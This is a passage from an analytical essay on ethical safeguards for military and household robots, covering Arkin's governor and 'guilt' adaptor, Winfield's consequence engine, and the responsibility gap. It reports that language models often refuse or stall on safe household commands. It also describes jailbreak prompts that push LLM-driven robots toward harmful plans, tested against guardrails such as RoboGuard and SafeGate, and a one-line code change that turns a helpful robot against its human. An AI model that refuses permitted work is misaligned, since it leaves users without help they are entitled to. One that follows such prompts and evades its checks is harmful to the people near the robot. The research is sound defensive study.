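The carnage score depends on similar numbers, because a programmer must decide how much damaged buildings, dead civilians and dead soldiers each count before adding them together. The treatment of the apartment building is also less protective than it sounds. The sample figures give the bomb a radius of 500 feet for structural damage and 2,000 feet for civilian casualties, so a building 600 feet away would count as undamaged even though its residents were well within the casualty radius. Whether the governor protects them depends on how well it counts people indoors.

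### What the governor takes on trust

In the simulator, the governor received correct information about who the enemy was and where the hospital stood. Arkin's group said that accurate recognition was a major assumption of their work. Arkin later described the design as "very preliminary" and listed finding better ways to tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. He told Weng that the prototype was never meant for use in the field and that the project ended around 2010. The Army gave him little or no feedback on it.

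The robot does not fire if it lacks evidence that a man is a fighter, but missing evidence about the surroundings makes it more likely to fire. A prohibition applies only when the blackboard contains the statements that trigger it. If a clinic opened last week and is missing from the map, the blackboard will not show that the target is close to a medical facility, and the governor will allow the shot.

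An engineer could correct this by requiring positive evidence of safety. The governor would then permit an attack only if a recent search of the area had found no clinic, with a threshold of certainty like the one for targets. The robot would forgo more lawful attacks, especially in towns, where nobody can be sure what is inside most buildings. This would suit Arkin's purpose, since he wanted a robot that acted conservatively.

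Sharkey made a broader criticism in his 2012 paper. He called the governor a "back-end system", meaning that it depended entirely on information from other systems, which other people would have to develop later. He wrote that it had no sensors of its own and could not tell a baby from a wounded soldier, or a granny in a wheelchair from a tank. He added that it had "no inference engine" and could not supply the common sense needed for decisions about distinction and proportionality.

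He was right that it is a back-end system, and Arkin's own statements support this, but he was wrong about the inference engine, at least in the prototype. The prototype had an interpreter based on Lisp, a programming language long popular in AI research, which matched the statements on the blackboard to the rules and worked out which rules applied. This is a very simple kind of inference. Given that a group of soldiers is close to a cemetery, the interpreter can infer that an attack is forbidden, but not that the soldiers are burying a friend.

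Sharkey's larger point is therefore sound, despite the error. Arkin's group said a more sophisticated reasoning engine could replace the interpreter, but this alone would not help much, because better logic cannot make up for a missing fact. Sharkey also said that Arkin was not researching either distinction or proportionality. This criticism is fair about distinction, but on proportionality it overlooks the search over weapons and release positions, which is a real, if flawed, attempt at the easy problem of doing less harm once somebody has decided to attack.

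Sharkey took a useful test from Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale. McDermott had criticized "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code does. He suggested giving the code a name like G0034 and seeing whether anybody was still convinced. Arkin's rule about cultural property would then read "if G0034 and G0035 are both true, do not fire". The rule is still sensible, but nobody would call it an artificial "conscience", as Arkin did in his final report, and the obvious question would be how the robot decides whether G0034 is true.

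A safeguard can be worth having even if it is a back-end system. A component that can only block or soften an attack should not make a given robot more dangerous, even if the information it receives is poor. The danger is that people will rely on it. An army might send a robot with a governor into a town where it would not have sent the same robot without one. If the recognition software is bad, the governor would then have contributed to deaths it could not prevent.

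### Robots that predict the outcome

Arkin tested his governor only in simulation. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, put a related idea into physical robots. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a "consequence engine", which simulates each action the robot could take next, predicts the result for the robot and any people nearby, and compares the results. Unlike the governor, which has to find a rule that fits the situation, the consequence engine can react to a danger nobody has written a specific rule for, as long as the simulation includes it.

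They used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A 60-centimetre square of the floor counted as a hole. One robot had the consequence engine and received the hole's position. Another played the part of a human and headed straight for the hole, which it could not detect.

The engine gave each predicted outcome a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. In Winfield and colleagues' illustrative example, the robot is safe if it stands still, but the human falls in, which scores 10 for her. If the robot moves into her path instead, they may collide, which scores 4 for both. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the human, so here it risks the collision.

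The robot evaluated about 30 possible actions every half second, looking ten seconds ahead for each. When it was alone, it always reached its goal without falling into the hole. When the second robot headed for the hole, the first robot always got there in time to turn it away.

Winfield and colleagues then added a third robot, so that two "humans" approached the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It usually had time to save one, but Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explained that it "dithers", setting off towards one, detecting the danger to the other, turning round and reaching neither. The successes depended partly on luck, since small differences in starting position and timing meant that the robot detected one danger slightly earlier.

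Winfield deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between them, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. But most of the failures had little to do with ethics. Under almost any moral theory, when two people are in equal danger, it is better to pick one at random and save her than to let both fall. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had already described this solution in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal harms chooses at random and sticks to its choice.

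Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) addressed the switching in a later version, described in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. They used two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. They agreed with Arkin that the ethical check should be a separate layer, so that it can act as a last safeguard and engineers can examine it independently. But their layer simulated outcomes instead of checking logical statements, and it imposed the highest-scoring action only if that action scored at least 0.2 better than the next best.

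In four experiments, this robot followed Asimov's order of priorities. It avoided a dangerous spot when left to itself, but went there when the other robot ordered it to. It also stopped the other robot from walking into danger, even when that meant delaying carrying out an order. None of the experiments had two people in danger. The margin of 0.2 would prevent some needless switching between actions, but as written it might also keep the layer from imposing either of two rescues that score equally well, because neither would be 0.2 better than the other.

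Like Arkin's simulated drone, these robots depended on good information. Overhead cameras tracked every robot, and the experimenters supplied the location of the danger. The software also assumed that the "human" would walk in a straight line, whereas a real person may stop, turn back or jump over the hole.

Because the layer is separate, engineers can also try to prove things about it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), which Winfield wrote with Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, describes a new version of the consequence engine for a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach for violations. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), this meant replacing the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it, which brought the engine closer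 to Arkin's use of logic. Such a proof can show that the robot always chooses the best of the outcomes it predicts, but not that the predictions are correct.

### One changed line of code

Winfield's group also showed how easily somebody could misuse such a robot. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had two NAO robots play a simple game. One button on the floor brought a reward and another a penalty. The robot standing in for a human did not know which was which, but its assistant did. The assistant predicted where the "human" was going and how good the result would be for each of them. Call these values *q*ₕ for the human and *q*ᵣ for the robot. The assistant chose the action with the highest total value *q*, which a single line of code defined:

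- With *q* = *q*ₕ, it pointed out the right button whenever the "human" headed for the wrong one.
- With *q* = *q*ᵣ, it ignored the "human" and went to the rewarded button itself.
- With *q* = −*q*ₕ, it waited until the "human" headed for the right button and then pointed to the wrong one.

A robot that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will hurt her. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but they doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering could not prevent misuse and that regulation backed by legislation was needed.

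Arkin's governor is open to the same abuse, since every rule has a setting that turns it off. Arkin requires two people to approve any change to the laws of war. This is a good defence against one angry officer, but not against a government that wants to remove the rules, because the government can appoint both people.

### Checking a language model's plan

By the mid-2020s, engineers were using language models to plan what robots do, and they faced a new form of Arkin's problem. A model may propose a dangerous action because it has misinterpreted the scene or a user has tricked it. Many solutions, like Arkin's governor, put a separate check between the plan and the motors. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes several kinds of check, including formal logic, simple filters on the robot's movements, and a second language model that evaluates the first one's plans.

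*LabGuard* (2026) takes an approach close to Arkin's. It turns a laboratory's written safety rules into monitors that run while a robot works. If the robot is about to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, the monitor blocks the action. A chemist can write this rule in advance because the danger is well known and easy to define.

Homes and offices are less predictable, so Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, used a language model to interpret general rules, such as one against harming people, for the robot's current surroundings. Their system, RoboGuard, gives the model these rules and a map of the objects and places the robot has found, but not the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot easily manipulate it. The model writes specific limits in temporal logic, a formal language for stating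 what must always or never happen. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against those limits and replaces the plan if it breaks them.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with prompts designed to make a robot do harm. In simulation, the most effective prompts led to an unsafe plan in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The robot still completed every safe task in the test with RoboGuard running. When the attacking software could also see RoboGuard's internal workings, the rate of unsafe plans rose to 5.2%. In a smaller set of trials on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every harmful plan.

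Ravichandran and colleagues also proved that any plan RoboGuard allows will stay within the limits it has written. The remaining failures came from the limits, for example when the model did not recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. In another test, RoboGuard wrote no limit to protect a person until the robot had found her and added her to its map. This was harmless because the robot was only exploring, but it is the same problem as the missing clinic. They acknowledged that RoboGuard needs an accurate picture of the world.

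Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, argued that such checks catch only what an engineer thought of beforehand. Their system, SafeGate, uses a language model to look for hazards in the command, the surroundings and what the robot knows about the person it serves, then applies fixed rules to the results. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and asks for help if important information is missing or a hazard is not in its library. Otherwise it authorises the command and draws up a "contract", a list of conditions that must hold while the robot works. A logic solver checks the plan against the contract, and a monitor stops the robot if any condition later fails.

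Obi and colleagues compared the first part of SafeGate, which decides whether to accept a command, with other systems on 230 household and similar tasks. SELP, another planner, checks its plans against formal constraints.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
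| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

The language models were safe mainly because they asked for clarification or refused so often, even when told to fetch a towel from a shelf. SafeGate also used GPT-4o, so its advantage came from making the model look for specific hazards and leaving the final decision to fixed rules, which is good evidence for separating the two jobs. However, the test had only 100 unsafe commands, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Obi and colleagues also designed both SafeGate and the test, and many of the tasks involved hidden hazards or missing information, which SafeGate was built to handle and RoboGuard was not.

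SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for clarification. For example, a robot might be told to take a bottle to somebody in the bedroom without being told what is in it. SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28.3% of these commands, while GPT-4o alone asked on 91.3%. Obi and colleagues acknowledged that this part needed more work. The models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably find more of the hazards.

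These systems partly answer Sharkey's complaint that the governor could not interpret its rules in context. A language model can infer that "do not harm people" means keeping a hot drink away from a toddler, which Arkin's Lisp interpreter could not have done. But the model may misinterpret a rule, and the logic that follows will enforce the mistake as strictly as a good rule. For a weapon, the safest arrangement would let the model add prohibitions but never remove one that lawyers had written, so its mistakes would usually stop the robot from firing.

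A failed check is harder to handle in a household robot than in Arkin's drone, which can almost always default to not firing. SafeGate's monitor halts the robot at once and rejects every later action until somebody intervenes. This is fine if the robot is carrying towels, but if it is halfway through lifting a patient out of bed, halting leaves her suspended in the air.

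## Responding when a robot does wrong

Even a robot with a governor will sometimes kill people it should not have, perhaps because its map is out of date or a wall collapses unexpectedly. Somebody then has to decide what the robot may do for the rest of the mission and who is responsible for the deaths. Arkin's group wrote software for both decisions.

### A number called guilt

Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, presented a component that changes a robot's behaviour after it has done unexpected harm. The adaptor keeps a running total, which they called guilt, and adds to it when an operator criticises the robot's conduct. The robot also assesses each shot by estimating the damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground, then comparing this with the damage that the governor predicted. If harm of any one kind exceeds the prediction by more than a set tolerance,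 the adaptor adds guilt. If the tolerance for civilian casualties is zero, a single casualty more than predicted increases the total.

The total never falls during a mission. As it rises, the robot loses its weapons, starting with the most destructive, because each class of weapon has its own threshold. The last threshold applies to all of them:

If *V*(guilt) > *Max*(guilt), the set of permitted lethal actions is empty.

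After that, the robot may still scout or keep watch, but it may not fire again until people have reviewed what happened. An operator can restore its weapons sooner by explicitly taking responsibility and submitting to an outside review.

Arkin and colleagues calculated how much guilt to add by adapting a psychological model of how likely people are to feel guilty. They weighted each kind of harm, added up the results and multiplied the sum by a factor for the mission's importance. The factor was 1 for low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The full formula also includes the operator's criticism and a starting threshold for each robot, but the worked example omits both.

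| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed | 25 |

In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter patrolled between two zones in which it could attack. It carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, and the mission was of medium importance. In the first zone it bombed an enemy unit, having predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Troops nearby found that two civilians had died, and the helicopter detected that the blast had badly damaged a building. It had underestimated both kinds of harm by one level, so the increase was

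0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75.

This was above the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disabled them. In the second zone the helicopter had to use its Hellfires, and again caused more civilian casualties than predicted. The total reached the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled all the helicopter's weapons.

### What the number leaves out

Arkin's group chose these values arbitrarily and did not recommend them for real missions. Some of the problems, however, would remain with other values.

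The adaptor mostly measures whether an attack kills more civilians than expected. On a mission of medium importance, each civilian death within the limit for the target adds at most 0.75, so a robot could kill 133 civilians and stay just below 100 if no single attack exceeded its limit. The importance of the mission also counts twice, because it raises the number of deaths the robot may cause without a heavy penalty and then reduces any penalty that remains. One casualty on the robot's own side disarms it at once, but a civilian casualty has very little effect. An army may well want a robot to stop immediately after shooting one of the army's own soldiers, and it is hard to see why shooting a farmer by mistake should not stop it too.

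Taking away the largest weapon makes sense if the robot misjudged the size of a blast. It helps much less if the robot mistook a wedding party for a platoon, since it can make the same mistake with a smaller missile. After the simulated helicopter had killed civilians once, the adaptor let it attack its second target with a less powerful weapon.

A simple calculation suggests that this is too lenient. Suppose that one robot in 20 has faulty damage-prediction software that badly underestimates the harm in half its attacks, and that a sound robot does so in one attack in 50. After one bad underestimate, the chance that the robot is faulty rises from 5% to about 57%. After two in a row, it is about 97%. If these figures were roughly right, a careful army would ground the robot after the first bad underestimate.

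It would probably ground every other robot with the same software, whereas in Arkin's design each robot keeps only its own guilt total. If an airliner crashes because of a design fault, regulators act before the other aircraft with that fault crash too. Arkin's group planned, but had not built, a review after the mission that could turn the causes of the guilt into new prohibitions, which might have corrected the fault itself.

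### Guilt, or a weapons disabler

Sharkey objected to the name "guilt". He had already borrowed the idea of wishful mnemonics to criticise Arkin's "conscience", and guilt was his main example. A person who feels guilty, he wrote, must at least be aware of her obligations and able to bear responsibility for what she did. Arkin's robot has a number that rises until, at a set value, the weapons stop working, just as a thermostat cuts off the heating at a set temperature. Sharkey thought "weapons disabler" would be a fair name for it, free of the "Dostoevskian baggage" of the word "guilt".

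Arkin claimed that a robot shows compassion if it strictly obeys the laws of war, since those laws already protect civilians and the wounded. Sharkey disagreed, replying that by that standard his refrigerator was compassionate, because it had never prevented his children from taking food when they needed it.

Little disagreement remained about the nature of the machine. Arkin's group stated in a footnote that the robot does not feel guilt as a human might, and that the word refers only to a variable. Sharkey got a detail wrong when he wrote that the machine relies on human input to detect violations, because it also assesses its own shots. The adaptor is also more like a fuse than a thermostat, because it keeps the weapons off until a person restores them, whereas a thermostat turns the heating back on when the room cools.

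The name "guilt" still matters, because people are quick to credit machines with feelings. Sharkey told the story of a mine-clearing robot that the roboticist Mark Tilden tested in Arizona in the 1990s. The robot had many legs and cleared mines by stamping on them, losing a leg each time. A US colonel who was watching stopped the test because he thought it was inhumane. An officer who can pity a machine can also trust one because he has heard that it feels guilty. He might even think that somebody has already been punished for the civilian deaths, when the only consequence is that a helicopter can't fire its missiles.

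None of this counts against having a disabler. When a robot's predictions have just proved wrong, its owners have good reason to doubt the next one, and a device that acts on this doubt without waiting for an order could save lives, especially if the radio is down. The disabler would be better with a lower threshold and a plainer name.

Arkin kept the name and, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, hoped to extend the idea by also giving robots that look after children or older people compassion, empathy and remorse. He acknowledged that artificial emotions encourage people to grow attached to machines and can do harm if nobody limits them. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) described a three-year project on robots that must reconcile ethical frameworks that lead to different answers. The simpler mechanism would also be useful outside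 war. A hospital robot that has bruised a patient while lifting her could lose permission to lift anyone but continue delivering meals.

### The responsibility gap

Disabling a robot that has killed someone does not tell the victim's family who is responsible, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that sometimes nobody might be. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argued that an operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manual describes, but not if it explodes for a reason he could not have known about, because he did not have enough control over it. Matthias thought that operators of machines that learn always lack this control, since nobody can predict what a machine will do after it has changed itself. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot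 bridge.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this kind of argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have made it clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft had reasons for the attack, but not reasons that could justify it, and a human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considered three candidates to take the pilot's place and rejected all of them:

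- **The programmers** built a machine to make its own choices. To blame them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commander** ordered the mission but did not determine what the aircraft would attack, so it would be unfair to punish him for its decision.
- **The aircraft** cannot suffer, so nothing that anyone did to it would be a punishment.

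Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that using autonomous weapons is unethical because nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. In an interview, *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (Sparrow, 2010), he said he came to the subject while reading about robot pets such as Sony's AIBO. He noticed how much of robotics research the military funded, and feared that military robots would blur responsibility for killing until no one could be held responsible for particular deaths.

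Few people have tried to fill the gap by blaming the machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the idea seriously, but it quotes the military ethicist George Lucas, who found it "utterly ludicrous". Lin and colleagues explained why it is unpromising. Punishment is meant to exact retribution, reform the wrongdoer or deter others. A corporation has "no soul to damn and no body to kick", as an English Lord Chancellor complained, but a court can fine it because it exists to make money. A robot has a body, but kicking it would achieve none of these aims. An army may scrap a dangerous robot, as a town may put down a dangerous dog, but only to prevent another injury.

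The premise about just war is more open to doubt. Soldiers already die and kill in accidents for which nobody is to blame, such as when a well-made shell goes astray, and few people think this makes artillery unethical. In a passage that Sharkey quotes, the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that trying people after the event is only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on it could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Sharkey replied that without accountability to enforce compliance, many more civilians could be in danger.

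Both could be right about different armies. If robots really did kill half as many civilians as human soldiers do, it would be strange to use soldiers instead just because a soldier can stand trial. But an army that nobody can hold accountable has much less reason to find out whether its robots kill fewer civilians or more. Accountability matters here mainly because it gives people a reason to test the robots and report their failures, and it can do that without identifying a culprit for every death.

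The responsibility gap also closes when somebody deliberately uses a robot to commit a crime. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article from a technology think tank, gives the example of Grace, who mixes poison into the sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent, and the law treats Grace as the poisoner. An officer who sends a robot to massacre a village is responsible in the same way, but responsibility is harder to assign when everyone involved meant well.

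### Signing for the robot

Arkin agreed with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible, but he thought an army could settle the matter before the mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, described a "responsibility advisor", a program that an operator has to get through before the robot will start. It has five steps:

1. The operator enters his name, military ID number and the date of his latest training, and a server checks that he may run the mission.
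2. He chooses a mission from a list that a superior has approved.
3. He reads every instruction to attack, in plain language, and accepts each one separately. The program also shows him related cases from the news and the laws that applied to them.
4. He reads and accepts any prohibition that has changed since his training.
5. He types his name to accept responsibility for the mission.

Some responsibility also falls on the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code. Arkin and colleagues thought it would be naive to claim that the program solved every problem of responsibility, and pointed out that courts already struggle to assign blame for war crimes committed by people.

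To test the prototype, an experimenter played an inexperienced user on two missions. One was based on a real event in 2006, when the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery. The other came from a video of an Apache helicopter crew that fired on three men planting a roadside bomb, killed two, and was then told to kill the third, who was wounded. The advisor displayed the relevant duties both times. This tested whether the right text appears on the screen, and left for later experiments the question of whether people who read it obey the law more often.

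Ticking boxes and typing his name may not be enough to make an operator responsible for what a robot does. Most people have accepted the terms of some software without reading them, and an operator on his fortieth mission may tick the boxes with as little thought. He may also know less about the robot's faults than anyone else involved, since he did not write the program or see all the test results. And he is a soldier under orders, so if he refuses to type his name, his commander can replace him with someone willing to do it.

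Sparrow objected that blaming a person for what a robot does would be unjust, but it is less unjust if the person agreed beforehand to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, defended a version of this they called "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. A general is a better choice than an operator because he can more easily refuse to sign or demand more tests first. Such an agreement could justify ending his career, but it is a poor basis for sending him to prison, because criminal guilt usually depends on what a person did, knew or ought to have known, and a signature changes none of these.

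The advisor's handling of overrides is more convincing. An operator can stop the robot from firing at any time, without giving a reason or asking anyone. Arkin described this to Communications of the ACM as "a big red button". Making the robot fire when the governor has refused is much harder. The screen lists and explains each prohibition the shot would break, and the operator must tick them off one by one. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must also authorise the shot, and the system sends a report to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues argued that the robot is then no longer autonomous but an extension of the soldier, and that those who gave the override are fully responsible, so there is no responsibility gap for that shot.

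They justified this second kind of override with Walzer's view that a statesman might break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" if he accepted the guilt. But they doubted whether the override should exist, and said it might be wise to leave it out so that the system could only err on the side of not firing. That seems right, because a catastrophe that only one particular robot can avert by breaking the laws of war must be much rarer than an angry officer with a compliant superior.

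The logic that combines the two overrides also has a flaw. The governor's permission and the operator's override go through an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. An operator might see a child and override an attack that the governor has allowed. If the governor detected the child at the same moment and withdrew its permission, the override would allow the attack. The need for a second person's approval ought to prevent this, but a stop command that always blocks an attack would be simpler and safer.

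### The commander and the tool

Lin and colleagues thought they could answer Sparrow without any new software. Their military robot would have the "slave morality" they had raised against Kant. It could choose how to carry out its orders, but not its own goals. A human soldier who says he was only following orders could have disobeyed, even if the consequences for him would be terrible, which is why the excuse did not save Nazi war criminals. A properly programmed robot could not intentionally disobey, so nobody can blame it. It is a tool, and an officer is responsible for his choice of tools. But if somebody had deliberately misprogrammed the robot or manufactured it badly, and the officer did not know, they held that the programmer or manufacturer would be responsible instead.

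Calling the robot a tool is only half of a reply to Sparrow. He already agreed that the robot could not be responsible, and the comparison does not settle whether the commander could be. If a soldier's rifle blows up and injures the man beside him, nobody blames the soldier for choosing that rifle unless he had some reason to expect the accident.

The comparison has some force, though. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow himself observed that the strongest form of his later argument, about respect for enemy soldiers, depends on thinking of the robot as doing the killing. That argument is weaker if the robot is only the means by which a commander kills. The responsibility gap also looks narrower when one pictures the aircraft as a very complicated bomb rather than as a pilot who has gone bad.

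### When the tool learns

Lin and colleagues concluded that machine learning made no difference, because a robot would learn better ways to achieve its goals but could not overwrite the goals themselves, which would include the laws of war.

Robots do harm through the means they use to reach a goal. Suppose an officer orders a robot to protect convoys on a desert road, under a fixed rule against attacking civilians. Over several weeks, the robot learns which approaching cars turned out to carry bombs, and it comes to treat any heavily loaded car with a lone male driver as an attacker. Then it kills a bricklayer driving home with sacks of cement. The robot's goal and rule have not changed, but it now counts different people as civilians, and the officer may have had no way of finding out.

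Arkin avoided this case by keeping such learning out of the ethical software. Any change to its rules had to wait until a mission was over, when the program would explain it to the operator. He could then argue that people can inspect everything the robot "believes", so responsibility rests with those who designed, deployed and commanded it. This argument works well for a short list of written rules, but not for the neural networks that now recognise people and vehicles, because nobody can read them in the same way.

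Matthias was right that nobody can foresee everything a learning machine will do, but foreseeing how often it will go wrong is often enough for blame. An officer can learn this from test results without understanding the robot's network. Suppose tests show that a robot wrongly fires at one civilian car in 1,000, and an officer posts it at a checkpoint that 2,000 civilian cars pass every day. He can expect it to fire at about two of them a day, even though he cannot predict which ones, so he can hardly call the resulting deaths unforeseeable.

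This makes the commander's responsibility depend on how the army tested the robot and what it told him. If the army froze the software after testing, gave him the results and told him where they applied, he is responsible for deciding to use the robot where he did. If it hid the results or never ran the tests, most of the blame belongs to those above him. If the robot goes on learning in the field, the test results soon stop applying to it, and the people who allowed this are to blame for taking a risk they could not measure. Sometimes everyone may have tested carefully and a fault still appeared that no reasonable test would have found. Then nobody is guilty, but the army should still compensate the victims and withdraw the robot.

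### Too many people to blame

Sharkey's worry about accountability was more practical than Sparrow's. Sharkey wrote that some people would hold the commander responsible for giving the order, but that this would be unfair if the fault lay with the person who programmed the mission, the manufacturer, or the senior staff and policymakers who decided to use the robot. Any of them could also claim that someone had tampered with the robot or damaged it. He concluded that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability "is not a moral option".

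Lin and colleagues mention an accident in October 2007, when a semi-autonomous cannon belonging to the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. Under the slave-morality argument, blame falls first on the officer who chose to use the cannon, and moves to the manufacturer only if the officer did not know about the fault. That leaves out the people who bought and maintained the cannon. Elsewhere in the same report, Lin and colleagues admitted that naming the commanding officer "may oversimplify matters", since a procurement officer or a manufacturer might be responsible if poor testing had let a design fault through.

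Civil courts routinely deal with harms for which several parties are responsible, which is a different problem from having no responsible party. A robot might hurt somebody because of a combination of a poor recognition program, a bad camera, a weak battery and a careless owner. As Lin and colleagues explained, a court can find one party 10% responsible for an injury and another 90%. In many places the law also lets a victim recover the whole sum from any one of the parties, so she does not have to wait while they argue about their shares.

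In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida in 2019 when he reached for a phone he had dropped, and his car killed a young woman standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. It did so even though this was an easy case for blaming the driver, since Autopilot only assists a driver, who is supposed to watch the road. Tesla would not have been held liable under a rule that the user always answers for the machine.

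Such judgments are far rarer in war. American law makes it very hard to sue the armed forces or their contractors over deaths in combat, and a civil verdict would not settle who had committed a crime. The military can also take a long time to publish the findings of its inquiries. By late November 2026, according to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

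Sharkey's objection is therefore strongest where the army that used the weapon also holds all the evidence. Dividing the blame requires knowing which version of the software was running, what the robot detected, who had seen the test results and who approved the mission. Arkin's advisor would record some of this, but it sends a report outside the army only when somebody overrides the governor. If the governor permits an attack that kills a civilian, no report goes out. An army willing to report every attack that harms a civilian could do so without any advance in robotics.

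## Testing whether a robot is good enough to use

To find out whether a robot is good enough before it puts civilians at risk, an army needs a standard and a way to test the robot against it. Arkin's standard was that a robot should obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, without getting worse at its mission. He thought engineers could eventually meet it, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium on such weapons until they met international standards. Lin and colleagues adopted this human baseline in their 2008 Navy report. They thought it seemed low, given how often soldiers break the rules, but important to meet.

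### Better than which soldiers?

Lin and colleagues gave two different standards for using a robot. In their introduction, they wrote that it has to do better than people. In their chapter on risk, they wrote that an army may use it as soon as tests indicate that its mistakes are, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. A robot that only equals soldiers may save the lives of the troops it replaces, but it doesn't make civilians any safer.

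"Average" and "typical" can also mean different things. Suppose that nine soldiers in a squad of ten never shoot a civilian by mistake, and the tenth does so once in every 100 encounters. The squad's average is 1 in 1,000. A robot with that error rate would match the average but do worse than nine of the ten soldiers, and the army could achieve a lower error rate than the robot's by taking the tenth soldier off patrol.

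The robot and the soldiers must also do the same job. If an army gives its robots the quiet roads and its soldiers the dangerous ones, the robots will look better than they are. For many jobs the fairest comparison is with a person who watches through the robot's cameras and decides when it fires. This person is out of danger too, so they may be calmer than a soldier at a checkpoint and harder for the robot to outperform.

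Arkin was right to add the condition about the mission, because without it a robot that never fired would pass. A tester therefore has to count the attackers the robot lets through as well as the civilians it shoots. The army must also consider how often it will use the robot. If the robot kills half as many civilians per patrol as soldiers do, but the army sends out three times as many patrols because no soldiers are at risk, civilian deaths will rise by half.

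Nobody has good figures on human soldiers' conduct to compare with a robot's. The evidence of misconduct that Arkin cited mostly covers soldiers' attitudes and lesser offences, so to make the comparison, an army would have to put soldiers through the same staged encounters as the robot.

### Which risks are acceptable?

Lin and colleagues listed consent among the factors that make a risk more or less acceptable. People object more to secondhand smoke than to smoking, even if it is less risky, because passive smokers did not choose the risk. Civilians near a military robot have not chosen the risk either. Lin and colleagues thought only the military command consents to the risk of a robot misbehaving, since it decides to use the robot.

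Lin and colleagues then asked whether the people at risk have to know about the risk. Enemy soldiers have no right to know what weapons they face, and an army's own soldiers have no general right to safety from its weapons. Lin and colleagues thought civilians had no right to know their level of risk either, and that explaining it to them might look like terrorism. They concluded that the morality of using robots did not depend on informed consent.

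The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Lin and colleagues suggested letting armed sentry robots guard a perimeter, as long as everyone understood that the robots would presume trespassers to be enemies. That proposal works only if someone warns the people living nearby. A farmer who knows what the robot will do can keep his goats away from it, whether or not he agrees to its presence.

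It also matters who bears the risk. Soldiers broadly understand that their work is dangerous, while civilians should not have to accept the same dangers. Suppose robot patrols save five soldiers a year but kill one more civilian than human patrols did. Total deaths fall by four, but the army has moved some of the danger from people who signed up for it to civilians. This would fail Lin and colleagues' standard, which requires robots to be at least as safe for noncombatants as soldiers are.

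The last two factors are how serious the harm would be and how probable it is. A ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth would be a catastrophe, but it is very unlikely to happen soon. Lin and colleagues gave no numbers, but they asked what probability of serious, moderate or mild harm from a robot would be acceptable, and how certain anyone could be when estimating it.

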